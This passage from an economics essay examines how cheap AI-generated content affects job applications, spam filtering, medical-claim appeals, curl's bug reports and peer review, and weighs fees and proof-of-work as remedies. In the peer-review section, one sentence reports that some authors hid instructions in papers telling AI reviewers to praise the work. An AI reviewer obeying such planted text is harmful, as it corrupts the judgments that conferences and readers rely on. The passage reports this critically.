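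On the other hand, a company hiring someone for several years will usually interview them first and can afford more checks than a client with a $100 job. A misleading letter may lead to a wasted interview more often than a bad hire. The proposals in the coding sample took an average of a minute and a half even before AI, so they tested effort much less than a letter that takes an evening.

Some employers never relied on letters. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) describes a hiring platform in Mexico that large companies use to screen applicants for jobs such as warehouse work, driving and retail. Applicants answer 42 questions in a WhatsApp chat, rating how much they agree with statements about things like following rules. An AI model trained for each company then predicts who will stay beyond 90 days. Given one worker who stayed and one who left, each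 company's model ranked them correctly at least 85% of the time. A model trained for one company did no better than chance when used for another.

An applicant could ask a chatbot how to answer such questions but would have trouble finding out which answers help, because the same trait can raise the score at one company and lower it at another. Alidaee and colleagues did not test this. Their accuracy figures also come from workers the companies had hired without the questionnaire, who had less reason to distort their answers than applicants do now.

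The Freelancer.com records are old, so their estimates of lost information are probably too low for 2026. In 2023 the platform's tool wrote a sixth of proposals, whereas by Stoller's figures more than half of candidates now use AI. The value of tailoring was still falling a year after the launch, and the changes on Upwork were still growing in early 2026. The records are less useful for estimating the effect on wages and on who gets hired, because AI can now do many small coding jobs by itself, and clients who use it that way don't need proposals from freelancers.

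## Email spam and filters since the 1990s

The hiring records from Freelancer.com and Upwork cover about five years at most. Email has a much longer record, because people who send spam (unsolicited bulk email) and people who filter it have been adapting to each other since the 1990s. Both sides automated their work long before AI could write a convincing letter. Email is still usable, so its history helps show what can keep this kind of escalation in check and who bears the burden.

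### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

A Bayesian filter starts with mail that people have already sorted into spam and wanted mail. For each word, it divides the share of spam that contains the word by the share of wanted mail that does. It then multiplies these ratios to get the odds that a new message is spam:

odds of spam = starting odds × ratio for first word × ratio for second word × …

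The table uses invented figures.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of wanted mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| free | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| meeting | 2% | 20% | 0.1 |
| agenda | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |

If half of all mail is spam, the starting odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1. A message with "pills" and "free" then has odds of 60 to 1, a 98% probability of being spam. If the sender adds "meeting", the odds fall to 6 to 1, and adding "agenda" as well lowers them to 1.2 to 1. The message still advertises pills, but the filter gives it only a 55% chance of being spam.

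Such padding can also make filters misclassify wanted mail. When users mark padded messages as spam, the filter starts to count words from the padding, such as "meeting", as signs of spam. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review, reports that frequent retraining limits the damage. It also cites Paul Graham, a programmer who helped popularise these filters and doubted that padding could easily outweigh a word as strongly associated with spam as "viagra".

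### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled filtering as a game in which both sides have something to lose. The filter gains 1 point for each correct decision. It loses 1 for letting spam through and 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a wanted message. At a penalty of 10, blocking is worthwhile only when the odds of spam are above 5.5 to 1, and at a penalty of 100, only above 50.5 to 1. A filter that is more careful with wanted mail is therefore easier to fool. In the example above, the spammer needs two innocent words to bring the odds below the first limit but only one to bring them below the second.

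The spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses 1 for each added word. The best strategy is to find the fewest words that bring the odds below the limit, and to add them if there are fewer than 20. Here two words are enough, so padding the message leaves the spammer with a net gain of 18 points.

The filter can respond by working backwards from the message it receives to the ones the spammer might have started with. In the example, with a penalty of 10, every spam message that contains "pills" and "free" ends up with all four words. These messages make up 6% of spam (20% × 30%), but only 0.001% of wanted mail contains all four words. The odds are 6,000 to 1, so the filter blocks the message. It can also let through a pharmacist's email about free pills that mentions no meeting, because spammers no longer send messages without padding.

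Dalvi and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on mail from a linguistics mailing list, which included 481 spam messages and 2,412 wanted ones. The table shows how many spam messages got through when the penalty for blocking wanted mail was 10.

| | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer doesn't adapt | 94 | – |
| Spammer adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Spammer substitutes synonyms | 408 | 164 |

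Padding defeated the ordinary filter completely, but the filter that anticipated it did as well as if the spammer had never adapted. It also blocked no wanted messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Synonyms were harder to counter than padding.

These results assume that each side knows a great deal about the other. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. They worked out how a spammer could learn enough about a simple filter to get past it. For example, a spammer with an account at the recipient's email provider can send test messages and see which ones reach the inbox.

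When Dalvi and colleagues let spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Once spammers had padded their messages with certain words, the filter stopped counting those words as signs of legitimate email. The spammers dropped them, the filter began to count them as signs of legitimate email again, and the spammers went back to using them. The filter's score therefore alternated between two levels, but the filter still beat an ordinary one in every round.

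### From words to senders

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes how spammers turned to botnets, networks of computers they had infected, after mail servers began to reject messages from internet addresses known for spam. When filters looked for familiar text, spammers wrote software that made every message slightly different. They also sent more messages to make up for the ones that filters caught, and by 2008 the estimated total was over 120 billion a day.

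Filters came to rely more on evidence that is harder to change than a message's wording, such as the reputation of the sending computer. Kanich and colleagues watched about 40,900 infected computers in the Storm botnet and found 81% of them on a single widely used blocklist. Most of those were on the list before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam.

Reputation is less useful if a spammer can pose as a reputable sender, and email originally let any computer put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now make such forgery harder. With SPF, the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sender adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the owner has published. With DMARC, the owner asks receivers to reject or set aside mail if neither check passes for the domain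 in the "From" line. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three.

Authentication shows which domain is responsible for a message but not whether the domain's owner is honest. A spammer can register a new domain and sign every message correctly, but the domain starts without a reputation and soon gets a bad one if recipients complain.

Those complaints are most useful when many people pool them. *Let Your CyberAlter Ego Share Information and Manage Spam* (2005) described filters that share users' reports as one of the two most effective and widely used kinds, the other being Bayesian and rule-based filters. It noted that Bayesian filters could not stop messages that contained only a link or a lot of random words. If one recipient in 1,000 reports a message, a provider that receives 100,000 copies can expect about 100 reports and can block the remaining copies after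 the first few reports. A company server that receives 50 copies will probably get no reports.

### What spam earns and costs

To measure how many people respond to spam, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm's network. They ran computers that relayed instructions to the infected machines, and changed the links in some of the spam to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites. They counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale.

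About 350 million emails for an online pharmacy led to roughly 10,500 visits and 28 sales, or one sale for every 12.5 million emails. At close to $100 each, the sales would have brought in $2,732 over 26 days, or about $7.80 per million emails. Hiring someone to send the spam would have cost around $80 per million. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, using computers they already controlled.

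Filters made spamming less profitable. Gmail put about 68 of every million pharmacy emails in the inboxes of the researchers' test accounts, Yahoo 17 and Hotmail none. With such thin margins, even an imperfect filter can make a campaign unprofitable. But if spammers can double their volume for almost nothing, they can make up the sales they lose to a better filter by sending more email. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their response rate to other campaigns because they studied only one botnet for a short time.

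Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue. The true ratio is probably higher, because the cost estimate covers only the United States and the revenue estimate is worldwide. In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) put the ratio at about three times that of car theft.

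Spam is therefore mostly a loss, with a small transfer to spammers. A few people do gain from it, and Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that some recipients want the advertising, since they buy the products. In the Storm campaign, though, spammers sent millions of unwanted messages for each person who tried to buy something.

Compared with a world without spam, the money spent on filters adds to the loss. But Rao and Reiley note that spam would cost much more if firms had not invested in stopping it, so this defensive escalation is a gain compared with having spam and no filters.

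### Spam written with AI

The best measurement of AI-written spam comes from researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda. They analysed hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had detected as spam or attacks between February 2022 and April 2025. The emails sent before ChatGPT show how often an AI detector mistakes human writing for AI, because almost none of them can have been written with AI. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Xintian Tina Wang, 2025) reports that in April 2025 AI wrote about 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails used for business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a colleague or supplier to get money.

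Spammers mainly used AI to correct mistakes and to produce several versions of the same message. The second use improved on an older technique, since Storm's software had already varied its messages automatically in 2008. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said the spammers' basic strategies had not changed.

The title of Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) is misleading, because the sample consists of mail that Barracuda caught. The post says that AI probably helps messages evade filters, but the sample can't show whether it does. To test it, researchers would have to send comparable human-written and AI-written messages in the same way and count how many of each arrive.

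### Whether AI-written spam gets through

Researchers at Teesside University tested whether three large email providers would block 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4. Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or money. Gmail let 86% through, Outlook 96% and Yahoo 10%. The test included no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show whether AI made a difference. With only 63 emails, the providers also had little of the evidence they would get from a real campaign, such as complaints from thousands of accounts.

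Figures from vendors are harder still to interpret. The *Phishing Trends Report* from Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, covers messages that passed a filter and that someone then reported. AI-generated messages made up 1% to 4% of these during most of 2025, then 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. According to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays*, the signs of AI included descriptive comments in an email's underlying code. That method would miss AI-written text pasted into an ordinary email. The December jump may also reflect a few large campaigns more than a general change in how people write phishing emails. Even a reliable share would not show how often AI-written mail gets through, because the data exclude mail that filters stopped.

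Filters that depend on wording seem vulnerable to rephrasing. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier work in which filters based on keywords and other fixed features did much worse after a language model rephrased the messages. It also tested two language models as filters, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 3,300 real emails and 19,800 variants. Both detected phishing well without special training but struggled to separate spam from wanted mail, a distinction that depends partly on the recipient's tastes.

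*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) repeats Google's claim to detect 99.9% of spam. The claim could be true even if Gmail lets most small, carefully written attacks through, because nearly all spam is sent in bulk. If all providers had missed 0.1% of spam at 2008 volumes, 120 million messages a day would have got through.

AI probably helps spam get past filters that read only the text, but there is no good evidence that it gets much more spam past the large providers. AI changes a message's wording, but it doesn't improve the reputation of the computer or domain that sends it.

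AI has a clearer effect on people who see the message. In an experiment with 7,700 people, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a language model emailed each person using information it had found about them online. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Generic emails did equally well whether a person or a language model had written them, so the advantage came from the personal details, not better prose. In an experiment with 101 people, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), personalised emails written entirely by AI got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts. Ordinary scam emails got clicks from 12%.

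Personalisation may be too expensive for ordinary spam, even though it is cheap per email. If it cost a hundredth of a cent per email, a million emails would cost $100. Storm's pharmacy campaign earned about $7.80 per million emails, so even if personalisation tripled that revenue, it would bring in only about $23. Personalisation makes more sense for fraud, where a single victim can lose thousands of dollars. AI may therefore change targeted fraud more than bulk advertising, even though it already writes a larger share of the advertising.

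### Blocked mail and small senders

The percentage of spam a filter catches, even 99.9%, doesn't measure how much wanted mail it blocks, since a filter that blocked everything would catch 100%. If a filter blocks one wanted message in 1,000, someone who receives 20 wanted messages a day loses about seven a year. These losses are hard to measure because the recipient may never look in the junk folder, and the sender may take the silence for a lack of interest.

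Small senders are probably at greater risk. Suppose a provider distrusts any sender whose mail draws complaints from more than three recipients in 1,000. A shop that emails 200 customers exceeds that rate with a single complaint, while a retailer that emails a million can receive 3,000 without exceeding it. A new sender also has no record, like newcomers on Freelancer.com. One solution is to pay a mailing company that already has a good reputation, in which case part of what small senders lose goes to that company as fees.

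Small providers face a similar disadvantage because they have fewer reports to learn from. Reiley and Rao found that economies of scale in stopping spam helped concentrate email among a few providers. Those providers can then set rules for everyone who wants to reach their users.

Pooled data, central filters and sender identity seem to have done more to keep email usable than sophisticated analysis of message text. Some people proposed making senders perform a computation or put down a deposit for each message, but email stayed usable without either. The Storm botnet varied the text of every email, yet hardly any reached the researchers' test inboxes, and Hotmail refused most of it at the mail server. The three defences also depend on one another. Spam reports are useful only if the provider can link them to a sender, and only a provider with many users gets enough of them. No experiment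 has measured how much each defence contributed.

### Why job applications are different

Spam filters can be strict without doing much harm because hardly anyone wants the messages they block. Deleting 1,000 of Storm's pharmacy emails unread would almost certainly not have prevented any purchases. At the recent rate of one hire per 291 applications, 1,000 job applications include three or four from people who would be hired. Most of the others also come from people who sincerely want the work, even if AI wrote their letters. An employer that treats AI-written applications as spam will therefore reject many honest people, including some well suited to the job.

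Pooling reports also works less well for job applications than for spam. Most recipients agree that a pharmacy advert is spam, so one person's report is useful to everyone else. Employers have much less reason to agree about applicants. The hiring models that Alidaee and colleagues studied, for example, did not carry over from one company to another. A shared list of rejected applicants could spread one employer's mistake to every other employer that uses the list.

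Behaviour is also a weaker clue in hiring than in spam filtering. Sending millions of messages suggests a spammer, but someone who applies for 300 jobs may be careless or may have been out of work for a year. Verifying identity would help employers reject fake applicants and duplicate applications. Proposals to identify AI agents could extend these checks to software that applies on someone's behalf, but employers would still have to choose among real people who want the job.

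## Surveys and case reports from hiring, medical claims, bug reports and peer review

Employers can't delete suspicious applications as freely as email providers delete spam, and they have more applications to deal with. Burleigh (2026) reports in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* that LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, says jobseekers are sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic. Jobseekers averaged 45 applications a month in May 2025, up from 22 in 2024, according to data from Simplify, an employment platform.

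### What application counts leave out

*The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) cites the recruiting firm Ashby for the rise from about 100 to 291 applications per hire. This ratio also rises when employers hire fewer people. If applications had grown by only the 30% that Shapero reports, hires would have had to fall by more than half to produce Ashby's ratio. The two figures start at different dates and cover different employers, so neither represents the whole labour market.

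Hiring has been weak. Burleigh reports that US job openings fell to a five-month low of 7.08 million in August 2026, and that monthly hiring was close to its lowest in ten years, excluding the pandemic. People who can't find work keep applying, with or without AI. Some of their applications go to jobs that employers aren't actively trying to fill. Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, estimates that these make up 18% to 22% of the jobs posted in a typical quarter. If a fifth of posts are of this kind and each attracts as many applicants as a real opening, they alone raise the number of applications per hire by a quarter.

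More applications do not necessarily mean worse matches. An employer with 300 applicants may find a better person than one with 100, if it can tell good applicants from bad ones. To judge whether matches have worsened, researchers need to know whom employers hired and how those people performed, so the Freelancer.com records are better evidence than any count of applications.

Estimates of how many applicants use AI vary widely. Stoller says more than half do but gives no source. Burleigh's figure is nearly two-thirds, but it includes using AI for interview practice and career advice. Survale's *AI Misconceptions and Recruiting Reality Checks* reports that fewer than 15% of over 300,000 candidates said they had used generative AI to improve their résumés and cover letters. Survale, which surveys candidates for employers, began asking in 2024, when fewer people used AI, and some candidates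 may not have wanted to admit using it.

The figures for employers are higher and even vaguer. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers for its *2026 Hiring Trends Report*, and 87% said their company used AI in at least one part of hiring. Insight Global, a consulting company, got 99% in 2025. Both surveys would count a company that uses AI only to schedule interviews, so they don't show how many applications AI judged.

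### Rejected candidates and slower hiring

Kitson (2026) reports in *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* that 89% of 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates, close to Cawley's figure of 90% for recruiters. The 500 respondents probably belong to the Greenhouse sample that Employment Practices Solutions describes, so their answers don't independently confirm Cawley's figure. Employers also seldom learn what became of the people they rejected, so the 89% measures suspicion. Greenhouse sells AI interviews, and its chief executive recommends offering one to every applicant.

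AI screening can also reject good candidates without anyone suspecting them of using AI. Salivio's *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates* (2026) reports on a survey of 424 recruiters and employers by CV-Library, a UK job site. In that survey, 35% of recruiters thought AI tools were making them miss strong candidates. In Greenhouse's US data, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not doing this. That is about 46 of the 219 recruiters counted in Greenhouse's *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report*.

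In a survey by Enhancv, which sells a résumé builder, about 64% of 538 candidates rejected without human feedback thought AI was responsible and 14% thought a person was, though none of them could see who had decided. The 25 US recruiters Enhancv interviewed instead blamed the number of applications, according to *What's the real cause of candidate rejections?* (Tilo, 2025). Both explanations could be true when an application goes unopened because recruiters have too many to read.

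Employers have mostly responded by adding work for people. In the UK and Irish sample, 90% had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, most often by adding a human interview. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis*, 39% of US hiring managers said they were holding more in-person interviews to check that candidates were genuine. Kitson reports that even shortlisted candidates in the UK and Ireland wait an average of 19 days for a first interview. Indeed told Walker that filling a job takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic.

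SHRM's *Recruitment Is Broken* reports that the average cost and time per hire rose over the three years to 2025, as more people used generative AI. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, presents this as a correlation. Employers with plenty of applicants can take longer to decide, so AI may not be the main cause.

Many jobseekers are unhappy with hiring, but their views of AI interviews are mixed. In the US, 46% say their faith in hiring has fallen, and 38% have abandoned an application because it included an AI interview. In the UK and Ireland, only 8% of jobseekers would refuse such an interview outright, and 57% of those who had taken a live one said it helped them show their skills. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* found that 38% of candidates thought better of the employer after a well-run AI interview, while 34% came away with a worse view.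 Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) describes another Greenhouse survey of 2,832 jobseekers, who would accept AI interviews if people reviewed the results and the rules were clear.

About half of US hiring managers also told Greenhouse that AI had improved the quality of candidates. The surveys therefore suggest that many applicants are worse off and many employers have more work, but not that everyone is worse off.

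### Medical claims

American patients and doctors often need an insurer's approval before treatment, and they can appeal if the insurer refuses. Insurers automated their side first. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. In 2024 a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company automated more of its reviews.

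Patients and doctors have begun to use AI of their own to contest insurers' refusals. Free services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health use the refusal and the patient's details to draft an appeal in minutes. Writing one used to take an evening and some knowledge of insurance.

Before these services spread, few people appealed, and those who did often won. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted 3.2 million refusals in 2023 by Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans mostly for older people. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of them, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Insurers therefore reversed about 306,000 refusals, while 2.8 million went unchallenged. People presumably appeal their strongest cases, and some win by supplying a document that was missing the first time. But if even a quarter of the unchallenged refusals would have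 been reversed on appeal, that is more than twice the number that were. In the market for individual insurance, KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals that were appealed.

Premier, a company that provides services to hospitals, estimated that American healthcare providers spent $25.7 billion in 2023 contesting refused claims, or about $57 per claim. Insurers eventually paid about 70% of those claims, so providers spent about $18 billion contesting claims that were ultimately paid. Hospitals have an interest in a high estimate, and this one leaves out the insurers' own costs.

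AI-written appeals can add to this waste or correct it, depending on how well the insurer judges them. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 treatments that would each cost 600. Forty of them are worth 1,000 each to the patient, and the other 60 are worth 200 each. Reviewing an appeal costs the insurer 50. Without AI, ten of the 40 patients with a good case appeal, and each spends time worth 100. With AI, all 100 patients appeal, and writing takes them no time.

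| | Worthwhile treatments approved | Other treatments approved | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patients appeal by hand, and the insurer judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Everyone appeals with AI, and the insurer judges correctly | 40 | 0 | 11,000 |
| Everyone appeals with AI, and the insurer's software refuses them all | 0 | 0 | −5,000 |
| Everyone appeals with AI, and the insurer approves them all | 40 | 60 | −13,000 |

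In the second row, escalation more than quadruples total surplus. The insurer pays for 30 more treatments than if the patients had given up, but it already owed them that care if their policies covered it. The last two rows show how automation on either side can destroy the benefit.

The published reversal rates date from before most patients could use AI to appeal, so they show how many refusals needed correcting but don't measure how well AI helps to correct them. Automated review is also spreading. In January 2026 the US government began a six-state pilot of AI-assisted approval for some treatments under traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme. The pilot pays the companies that run the reviews a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse treatments.

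### Bug reports to curl

curl is free software for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and servers contain perhaps 30 billion copies of it. No company owns the project, and when Stenberg (2025) wrote *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, seven maintainers handled its security reports. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, records on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that from 2019 the project paid people who found security flaws. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

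Some people then submitted AI-written reports without checking them. Stenberg's slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash never happened, and the debugging output was invented. In 2025 the project received three or four reports a week, and assessing one usually took several people from hours to days. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. It also left HackerOne, the website through which it had received them, but returned in March.

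The reports became much better even as more arrived. According to daniel.haxx.se, by April they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Many of the others described ordinary bugs. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that invented reports had almost disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI.

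Ending the payments may have discouraged people hoping for easy money, but better AI probably mattered more. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend.

Good reports were exhausting too. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure* (2026) describes how Stenberg, who already worked 50 hours a week, spent nearly every day on them and worried about the rest of the team. daniel.haxx.se's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced a break in July, during which the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports. daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

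The relief was temporary. In one week of October about ten new reports arrived each day, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The team now handles all but the most serious reports in public, so outsiders can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. The project has also limited how many proposed code changes each contributor can have open at once.

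Ignoring the reports would be worse, because attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Anthropic found the one high-severity vulnerability, the first since 2023, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. These fixes make curl's users safer, but most of the work falls on a few maintainers, while the companies that build curl into their products mostly pay nothing.

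The maintainers also use AI to analyse their code and review changes. In late October they joined a free service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software for security flaws. After the first scan, they received one email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts on them.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
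| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The AI had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases but had greatly exaggerated the importance of most of these problems. Many involved combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. By mid-November the team had not dealt with 11 of the reported bugs, and Stenberg was thinking of leaving the programme if later findings were as trivial.

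### Peer review

At machine-learning conferences, people who submit papers also review each other's work, so the same people can use AI both to write papers and to review them. ICLR, one of the largest, received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 meeting, up from roughly 7,300 two years earlier. AI is only part of the reason, because the field has also grown. Each paper needs several reviewers, and reviewers with too much to read have a reason to let AI do the work.

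*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at four conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. The method estimates an overall share and does not identify which reviewers used AI. Pangram, which sells an AI detector, later classified every review for ICLR 2026 and judged 21% of them to be entirely AI-written, compared with 1% of the papers. Pangram benefits commercially from alarming figures, but modest errors could not explain such a large gap between reviews and papers.

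*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona et al., 2024) found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 gave higher scores than human reviews of the same papers. A borderline paper that received an AI-assisted review was about 5 percentage points more likely to be accepted. When places are limited, papers that get in this way displace others, and the conference risks accepting weaker work. Some authors have also hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to praise the work.

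Conference organisers have responded with rules on AI use. ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of AI and holds them responsible for what they submit. ICML, another large conference, had two policies for reviewers in 2026, one that banned AI and one that allowed limited help. It rejected about 500 papers linked to reviewers who broke the ban after agreeing to it. These penalties don't reduce the amount reviewers have to read.

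AI can also make human reviews better. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues gave some reviewers AI-written suggestions for making vague or mistaken comments more useful. About 27% of those reviewers revised their reviews. The AI commented on the reviews, but the reviewers still judged the papers themselves and could reject bad advice.

### The effect of cheap verification

curl's reports improved partly because software can test a claim about software. AI now often supplies a reproducer, a short program or set of steps that triggers the fault. The maintainer can run it instead of trusting the text. More importantly, the sender's AI can run it first and discard the claim if nothing happens. An applicant's AI has no such test of whether its principal would be good at a job. It can test only whether a letter is likely to pass the employer's filter, so a better model may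 produce a more persuasive letter without making it any more accurate.

How long each report takes to check determines whether a team can handle a flood of good ones. Suppose a team has 100 hours a month for reports.

| | Reports | Real problems | Hours to check each report | Total hours | Hours per real problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor AI reports | 20 | 1 | 4 | 80 | 80 |
| Good AI reports | 60 | 36 | 4 | 240 | 6.7 |
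| Good AI reports that are quick to check | 60 | 36 | 1 | 60 | 1.7 |

In these invented figures, better reports greatly reduce the effort per discovery but give the team more work than it can handle. The team can keep up only when checking also gets faster.

In late 2026, curl is closest to the second row. A reproducer shows that a fault exists but not whether it endangers anyone, which AI is still poor at judging. Stenberg notes that good reports take longer to assess than bad ones, although the fix is usually quick. The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, a software security company, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

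Medical appeals are harder to check than a reported software crash but easier than a job application. A reviewer can compare the patient's records with the terms of the policy, though judging whether a treatment is necessary takes expertise. In peer review, a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, but repeating a large experiment may cost more than a year of the reviewer's work. Employers can quickly check a qualification or a past job, but they usually find out how well someone does the work only after hiring them or by paying for a trial.

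## Fees, caps and scarce signals

Employers can't quickly check whether an application is accurate, but they may be able to give people a reason to send fewer. The time it took to write an application used to discourage people from sending many, and spending that time showed interest in the job. Making applications easier can therefore hurt both employers and applicants, as Weinberg and Zou (2016) argue in *Signal to noise in matching markets*.

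Longer forms no longer make applying take more effort, because an AI agent can fill them in. Employers and platforms could instead charge for each application, limit how many a person sends, or give each person a few tokens to show which jobs they want most.

### Computational postage

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer must solve a puzzle before an email goes through. *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) describes the best-known version, hashcash. The sender's computer feeds the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number into a function whose output looks random. It keeps changing the number until the output starts with enough zeros. Finding an output that starts with twenty binary zeros takes about a million attempts on average, but the recipient's computer can check the answer in one.

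The puzzle has to be hard enough to stop spammers without stopping anyone else. Laurie and Clayton first considered a spammer who buys computers, each costing about $1 a day to run, and wants $1 a day in profit from each. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents per email, as they once had, the spammer would need to send 2,000 emails a day from each computer. A puzzle that takes 43 seconds to solve would limit each computer to that number.

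However, many spammers use other people's computers. If they controlled a million of them, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each computer to 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes. An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, so it would spend almost six hours a day on puzzles.

The two limits would have stopped some honest senders from sending their usual mail. Laurie and Clayton looked at one day's email from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider and found that one limit would have stopped 0.6% of them and the other 1.6%. When they counted by the hour, the share rose to between 5% and 13%, because many people switch on their computers shortly before sending several emails.

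A tiny charge per email would make spam unprofitable for most spammers if they had to bear it themselves, since the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email. But Storm's operators would have met the charge using computing power from other people's infected computers. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable.

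### Whom a small fee stops

A fee in money is harder to pay with a stolen computer, and most job applicants are real people who would pay it themselves. The table shows how four invented applicants would respond to a fee of £3 per application.

| Applicant | Gain from getting the job | Chance per application | Average gain per application | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly suited, with an AI agent that applies everywhere | £5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | £1 | No |
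| Well suited, with a conventional CV | £5,000 | 1 in 100 | £50 | Yes |
| Well suited, with a CV that employers usually pass over | £5,000 | 1 in 2,500 | £2 | No |
| Fraudster who wants access to the employer's systems | £100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £100 | Yes |

The fee stops the poorly suited applicant, but also the third one, who might be returning to work after years of caring for a relative. It doesn't stop the fraudster, who has the most to gain. It can also exclude people who would benefit from applying but can't afford to. The second applicant needs about 100 applications to get a job, and someone out of work may not have £300 to spend on them.

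Huang, Burtch and colleagues (2025) studied an online labour platform that began charging workers to apply for jobs (*Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion in Online Matching*). Workers sent fewer applications, chose jobs that suited them better and put more effort into standing out, and matching improved. But they also became more cautious, applying less often to employers who were in other time zones or spoke another language, and more often for work that used skills they already had. A fee may therefore make it harder for people to move into new kinds of work. The platform didn't assign the fee at random, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment's.

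*Application Costs and Congestion in Matching Markets* (He and Magnac, 2022) reports an experiment in a real matching market that used versions of Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance. A low application cost reduced congestion without making the matches worse.

An employer in Ethiopia attracted more talented applicants by paying people a small sum to apply. Marginal Revolution's *Should you make it easier for people to apply?* (2021) quotes the study's abstract, according to which applying was expensive and abler jobseekers tended to face higher costs. This reverses Spence's assumption that a signal costs abler people less, and in such a market a fee would drive away the applicants an employer most wants. This is less of a concern where AI has already made applying almost free, since a small fee would restore only part of the old cost.

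A fee can be charged in time instead of money. The half-hour AI interview at micro1, which three-quarters of applicants abandoned, was such a fee, although it also gave the employer information. An employer can also exempt some applicants from the fee, as in Qian and Yu's two-track rule.

### Refundable deposits

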